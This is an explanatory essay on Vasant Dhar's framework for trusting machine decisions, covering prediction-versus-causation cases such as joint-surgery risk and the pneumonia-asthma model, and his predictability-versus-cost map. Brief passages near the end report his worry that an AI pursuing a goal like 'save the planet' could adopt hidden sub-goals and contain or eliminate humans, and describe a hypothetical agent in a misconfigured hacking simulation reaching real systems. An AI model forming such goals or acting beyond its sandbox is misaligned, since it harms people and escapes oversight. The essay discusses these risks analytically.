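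Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation cost Medicare, the US health program for older people, about $15,000, and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets little from it. They took the records of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, trained a model with 3,305 variables on two-thirds of them, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, about 24% did. For the riskiest 1%, the article's text gives 56% and its table gives 43.5%.

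The researchers then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients at ordinary risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who, by the article's count, would not have died. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which accuracy does not measure.

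An analyst needs some causal knowledge even to treat a decision like this as a "pure prediction problem." Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that the surgery has little effect on who dies later in the year. They left out deaths in the first month because surgical complications might have caused them. They also used signs of need, such as visits to the doctor for joint pain, to check whether the riskiest patients had more to gain, and found no significant difference.

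Later research on the same operations returns to the question of causes. The model in *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* assigns a higher risk to a patient who died within a year than to one who survived in about 76% of such pairs. Age is its strongest predictor, but poor kidney function, anemia and low levels of the blood protein albumin are also associated with higher risk. The article recommends improving the condition of some high-risk patients before surgery. A surgeon who treats anemia to lower the risk needs to know that it contributes to the deaths, which the model's accuracy does not establish. The article describes these lab values as markers of limited reserve.

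### When a good prediction gives bad advice

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and 0.5 for guessing.

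Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, and one rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that they could not see, perhaps one involving pregnant women, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients despite its lower accuracy.

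Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model whose parts people can inspect:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. It scored 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). It too associated asthma with lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The earlier project had not noticed these last two associations, which may have the same explanation. In this kind of model, a doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it.

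This case is a serious problem for Dhar's standard. The asthma pattern is unexpected, and it holds in patients the model has not seen, because they received the same intensive care. It would also pass an out-of-time test, as long as hospitals kept their policy. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that a model gets high test accuracy by predicting such things. He calls this one a good model for a health insurer, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, while a doctor is deciding what care to give.

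Updating the model would be a poor safeguard here. If hospitals followed the uncorrected model and sent asthmatic patients home, more of them would die. The next version would correctly predict that asthma is dangerous, but from data on deaths that the earlier version had helped to cause.

Dhar's definition of "actionable" covers this case if read strictly. He asks for a reliable estimate of the outcomes an action would bring, and records of asthmatic patients in intensive care provide little evidence about asthmatic patients at home. But he judges that reliability by predictive power, and a test on held-back records cannot detect the error.

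### How predictable are people's lives?

Dhar expected large datasets to help social scientists predict accurately even before they understood the causes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of American children born around 2000. The data contained 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They picked six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They gave 160 teams the outcomes for half the families and scored the teams' predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

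The score was

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than predicting the average would. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the truth, and children with unusually high or low grades were among the hardest to predict.

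The teams had detailed data but only about 2,000 families to train their models on. The contest is therefore a better test of what detailed records can do than of Dhar's claim for very large samples. It still gives reason to doubt that thousands of variables will make a person's future predictable. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check, before using a complex model, whether it is accurate enough for its purpose and whether it beats a simple one.

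Researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the same study. Salganik and colleagues see three ways to reconcile this with such weak predictions. First, social scientists may understand children's development much less well than they thought. Second, prediction may be a poor measure of understanding, which can also come from careful description or from estimates of cause and effect. Third, their theories may be correct but not explain why lives should be hard to predict, whereas some theories of the weather and the stock market do explain why those are. Dhar would probably favor the first. The training program shows why the second is also possible, because its effect on pay is real and worth knowing but would hardly improve a forecast.

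For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict. They think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.

A 2025 reanalysis of the contest, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, notes that R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes. In the training data, 6% of families had faced eviction, while 21% of the main caregivers had lost a job. Predicting the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of about 0.056 for eviction and 0.166 for job loss. An R² of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a reduction in error of about 0.003 for eviction and 0.008 for job loss. This is a reason not to rank the outcomes by predictability, but it doesn't make the predictions better.

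Other kinds of data may be more informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. According to its full title, the models' predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. The results may not apply to today's pupils, whose schooling is different. The study also leaves the question of why the essays are so informative to future research.

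## How did the essay lead to Dhar's test for trusting a machine's decisions?

In 2013 Dhar already expected computers to make many decisions without people. In *Data Science and Prediction* he called computers "inherently better decision makers than humans" on many kinds of problem. A computer could be better by being cheaper, more accurate or able to handle more decisions. He did not say how good a computer had to be before someone should let it decide.

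The essay contained most of what Dhar needed for his test. It called an insight actionable if past data gave a reliable estimate of the returns from acting on it, and it used PayPal as an example of a firm that made such estimates. As an invented example, suppose two customers each want to send $100, and PayPal puts the chance of fraud at 0.1% for one and 5% for the other. The expected losses are 10 cents and $5. If PayPal earns $3 on each payment, it should accept the first and refuse or investigate the second.

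Dhar had come closer to the question in his draft of March 2012. He wrote there that the shift to computers as decision makers raised issues ranging from "the costs of incorrect decisions" to ethics and privacy, and he left those issues to business, law and ethics. In the printed essay, he replaced this sentence with a remark about Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He also added the example of PayPal, a firm that managed mistakes well. Less than three years later, the cost of mistakes made up half of his test for trusting a machine.

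### Predictability and cost per error

Dhar published the test in May 2016 in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*. He was surprised that, given the stakes, people had no framework for choosing which decisions to delegate to algorithms. He based his own framework on 25 years of work with collaborators on prediction systems in finance, healthcare, education and sports. The 2013 essay was one stage of that work, so it was not the framework's only source.

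Dhar sorts problems by predictability and cost per error, which he calls "two independent dimensions" in a passage quoted in NYU Stern's *In a feature article, Professor Vasant Dhar discusses artificial intelligence* (2016). Predictability is how much better than chance the best current system does, and cost per error is the harm done by one wrong decision. The NYU Center for Data Science describes his chart of the two, the Decision Automation Map. Predictability runs along the horizontal axis from "random" to "sure thing", and cost per error runs up the vertical axis. A rising line, the automation frontier, divides the chart. Problems below the line can go to a machine, and those above it should stay with people.

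Spam filtering can be left to a machine because a filter that loses an occasional message does little harm. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), which adopts Dhar's map, lists it with bidding for display advertisements among the tasks that firms have long automated. Long-term trading is at the random end of the predictability scale. Driverless cars are near the "sure thing" end because the physics and technology are well understood, but they need to be far more predictable than a spam filter because a crash can kill. Software that quizzes young children and adjusts to their level is much easier to trust, since a badly chosen question does almost no harm.

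Diabetes prediction is harder to place because its side of the frontier depends on what people do with the predictions. In an interview about his 2025 book, Dhar told Gerry Baker, editor at large of *The Wall Street Journal*, that a healthcare model might reach 75% or 80% accuracy. He was not willing to accept the consequences of a wrong or missed cancer diagnosis at that level. A diabetes model with the same accuracy would stay on the human side if doctors used it to choose treatments. But in the 2013 essay Dhar only suggested watching certain patients more closely, and an unnecessary check-up does little harm, so the same model could fall on the machine side when used that way.

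The positions also change over time. More data or better technology can move a problem to the right, and a change in regulation or social attitudes can raise or lower the cost of an error.

### Reconstructing the frontier

A simple calculation shows why the frontier rises. It is a reconstruction, not Dhar's own formula, and it uses accuracy as the measure of predictability. Let p be the machine's accuracy, C the cost of an error and T the largest expected loss per decision that someone will tolerate. The machine errs in a fraction 1 − p of its decisions, so it may decide when

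(1 − p) × C < T, or C < T / (1 − p)

With T = $1, an error may cost up to $10 at 90% accuracy, $100 at 99% and $1,000 at 99.9%. If an error costs $20,000, the error rate must be below 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%. Each tenfold increase in the cost of an error requires a tenfold cut in the error rate. Since the last few errors are often the hardest to remove, a system that is 99% accurate may still be far from the frontier.

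Trading seems to break this rule because correct decisions earn money. Dhar told Baker that his trading algorithms are right between 50% and 54% of the time. At that accuracy, the rule would put the highest tolerable cost at about $2 per error, but he still trusts them with his money. Suppose a good trade earns $100 and the algorithm is right 52% of the time. Good trades then earn an average of $52 per decision, which the trader can use as T. A bad trade may therefore cost up to $52 / 0.48, or about $108.

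Repetition makes this small edge more dependable. If every trade wins or loses $100, a trader who makes 1,000 independent trades at 52% accuracy finishes ahead about 89% of the time, ignoring fees. Dhar compares this to tennis, where Boris Becker won only 52% of his points but almost 80% of his matches. A patient cannot spread the risk of one operation across a thousand others. For her, an expected loss of $1 from a small chance of disaster is different from the same expected loss from frequent small losses. The 2013 definition of "actionable" covered this difference because it required the whole distribution of returns, but an average cost per error leaves it out.

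The result also depends on what counts as a decision. Dhar gave Baker a figure of 99.999999% for driverless cars, explaining that a machine can get very good at telling a tree from a lane. That is one error in 100 million. With T = $1 per decision, an error could cost up to $100 million, so the car would pass easily. But if the car makes ten such judgments a second, or 36,000 an hour, that tolerance would allow an expected loss of $36,000 an hour. With a tolerance of $1 per hour of driving, an error could cost no more than about $2,800. A death would cost far more than that, although most misread objects don't cause one.

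### Why language models made trust harder

The 2016 map has a place for each problem, which suits a model built for one task. A language model can draft an advertisement, answer a medical question and write software, so it has no single place on the map. Dhar describes this as a change from AI as an application to AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article in the same magazine that had published the essay.

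In the article, Dhar connects two strands of his work. He cites the 2013 essay for the view that accurate prediction was machine learning's test of knowledge, and the 2016 article when he calls trust one of the biggest challenges society will face as AI spreads. He no longer considers accurate prediction enough to justify trusting a machine's decisions. He gives three reasons, each of which makes a different part of the calculation less certain.

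People can't tell what a neural network has learned by looking at its connections. Dhar's example is software that accurately predicts the function of proteins but does little to explain the underlying mechanisms. Its results are also sensitive to how the input represents the molecule. A user can measure such a system's error rate on known cases but can't inspect its reasoning to find out where it will fail. With language models, a wrong answer can also look as credible as a right one. Dhar points out that their designers did not explicitly build them to be truthful, and that the training meant to prevent bad behavior does not always work.

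Language models can also give different answers to the same question, whereas people expect machines to be consistent. This is the easiest of Dhar's worries to fit into the framework, because a tester can measure the error rate by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model answers correctly nine times out of ten, its error rate on that question is 10%. One correct answer is weak evidence, though, so testing requires more trials than it does with a model that always gives the same output.

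Hidden sub-goals are a more serious difficulty, which Dhar treats as a risk to human existence. If someone tells an AI system to "save the planet", he writes, nobody knows what intermediate goals it will adopt. It might conclude that humans are the greatest threat and decide to contain or eliminate them. On the map, this means that nobody can set an upper limit on C, the cost of an error. Even a very low error rate is little comfort if an error could mean the loss of everything. Dhar doesn't estimate how likely this is. He ends by calling trust and alignment (making an AI system's goals match people's intentions) "disconcertingly unaddressed".

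### *Thinking With Machines*

Dhar kept the framework and its two axes, but its name has changed. He called it a "trust matrix" in a 2018 talk, *When Should We Trust Machines?*. It became the "trust heatmap" in his book *Thinking With Machines*, which Wiley released on 18 November 2025, according to Business Wire's *AI Pioneer Vasant Dhar Releases Groundbreaking New Book*. Using AI at Work's *Using AI vs Human Intelligence*, an interview for business leaders, calls it a "trust map".

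According to Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter post about the book, trusting an algorithm means deciding that its errors are rare enough, or do little enough harm, to tolerate. Driverless cars did not yet meet this test, because their sensors could fail and they were not as good as people at taking in their surroundings. Dhar thought people might look back on 2025 as the year this began to change. The post also gives an example of a change that makes a machine harder to trust. A company that makes its chatbot seem more empathetic may attract more users, but it also raises the risk that some of them develop delusions, so errors do more harm even if the chatbot gets no more facts wrong.

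Dhar still holds his earlier view of what computers can do, although Business Wire's announcement advertises an explanation of "why humans must remain in control", which sounds more cautious than the 2013 essay. When Baker asked whether machines would do better than most doctors and fund managers, Dhar said that was largely true. In 2015 he had agreed with Scott Galloway, a colleague at NYU Stern, that private equity and venture capital were safe from automation, but he told Baker he was no longer sure.

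The book adds questions about governance, which Dhar groups under restrictions, obligations and rights. A restriction keeps machines out of some activity altogether. Dhar asks whether a robot should be allowed to arrest someone at home for not paying taxes, and he thinks probably not, because of the kind of society it would create. Better accuracy would not change that answer, so it can't come from the map. Under obligations, he asks whether a chatbot that acts as a companion or therapist should owe its user a duty of care, as a doctor does. His example for rights is an AI agent that runs a business so well that it carries on after its owner dies. Someone would have to decide whether the agent could sign contracts or dismiss the board, and Dhar suggests the legal rights of corporations as a possible model.

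Dhar also worries that people will gradually give up power to machines, without any machine having bad intentions. Software already screens job applications and increasingly conducts interviews. This exposes a gap in the framework, because how serious an error is depends on whose losses are counted. If an employer's software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant loses a job, but the employer may lose little because it can hire someone else. An employer who counts only its own losses will leave the decision to the machine. Dhar wants the law to settle who is liable when AI does harm. Liability would make the employer count some of the applicant's loss too.

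### Where the test runs into trouble

Using the map requires knowing the error rate, which requires records of how past decisions turned out. Dhar gave Baker an example from his own life. Two experienced urologists could not explain his high level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to check for prostate problems. He wanted a doctor who could say how thousands of patients with the same pattern had fared, but the medical profession does not track outcomes that systematically. Without such records, nobody can tell which side of the frontier the decision is on, or how often the doctors themselves are wrong.

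The error rate also has to hold for new cases. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar concedes that a model trained to predict pneumonia in one hospital would not necessarily do as well in a nearby one, let alone in another country. He expects general models to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations, but says it is impossible to know whether their actions in a particular situation will match people's intentions. Even a carefully measured error rate on familiar cases is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones.

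Even with good records, using a single cost for every error can be misleading, because missing a sick patient usually costs far more than a false alarm. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 diabetes patients will develop complications. A missed case costs $20,000 and a false alarm costs $50.

| Model | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 50 | 0 | 95% | $1,000 |
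| Flags some patients | 20 | 100 | 88% | $405 |
| Flags many patients | 10 | 300 | 69% | $215 |

The least accurate model costs the hospital the least. Dhar measures predictability against chance, so the model that flags nobody would not mislead him. But to choose between the other two, the hospital needs a separate cost for each kind of mistake. The two dimensions are also less independent than he suggests, because the hospital can lower its average cost per error by accepting more of the less costly errors.

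Another difficulty is that the map gives a whole problem one position. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues that automation also involves choosing which cases to give to the algorithm, based on how likely the algorithm and the human are estimated to err on each one. The paper was not a response to Dhar, but its argument applies to his map. Suppose an error costs $500, and a machine has an error rate of 0.1% on the easy 90% of cases and 10% on the rest. Its expected loss is $5.45 per case overall, which exceeds a $1 limit, but only 50 cents per easy case. The machine could therefore take the easy cases and leave the others to people. Raghu and colleagues report that even basic rules for dividing cases improved results in heavily studied medical applications.

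Their emphasis on human error also matters because a fixed limit on expected loss can leave a decision with a person who does worse than the machine. If a mistake costs $20,000 and a machine makes it in 0.006% of cases, the machine's expected loss is $1.20 per decision, which is over the limit. But if a person makes the same mistake in 0.01% of cases, the person's expected loss is $2.

A firm also doesn't have to choose between full automation and none. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) treats automation as a matter of degree. Its model includes the cost of human oversight and the probability that a failure leads to harm, which depends on how much of the work is automated. Suppose a machine has an error rate of 0.02% and each error costs $20,000, for an expected loss of $4 per decision. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten reduces this to 40 cents. If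 the review costs $2, the total is $2.40 and the reviewer is worth paying, but she would not be at $5. This model is more useful to a manager than a single line on a chart, but someone must also estimate how often failures become harmful at each level of automation.

Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in how easily people catch their failures. Suppose two language models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 30 wrong answers and replies "I don't know" ten times, while the second gives two wrong answers and replies "I don't know" 38 times. If a firm passed every "I don't know" to a person, it would catch 38 of the second model's 40 failures but only ten of the first's.

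The cost of an error can also be uncertain. Suppose a security firm has an AI agent practice breaking into computers in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected the agent to the internet. On Dhar's map, the test looks safe to leave to a machine because a simulated break-in harms nobody. But a break-in could now damage a real company's systems, so the cost per error is higher than the testers think. They can't correct the map until they discover the mistake.
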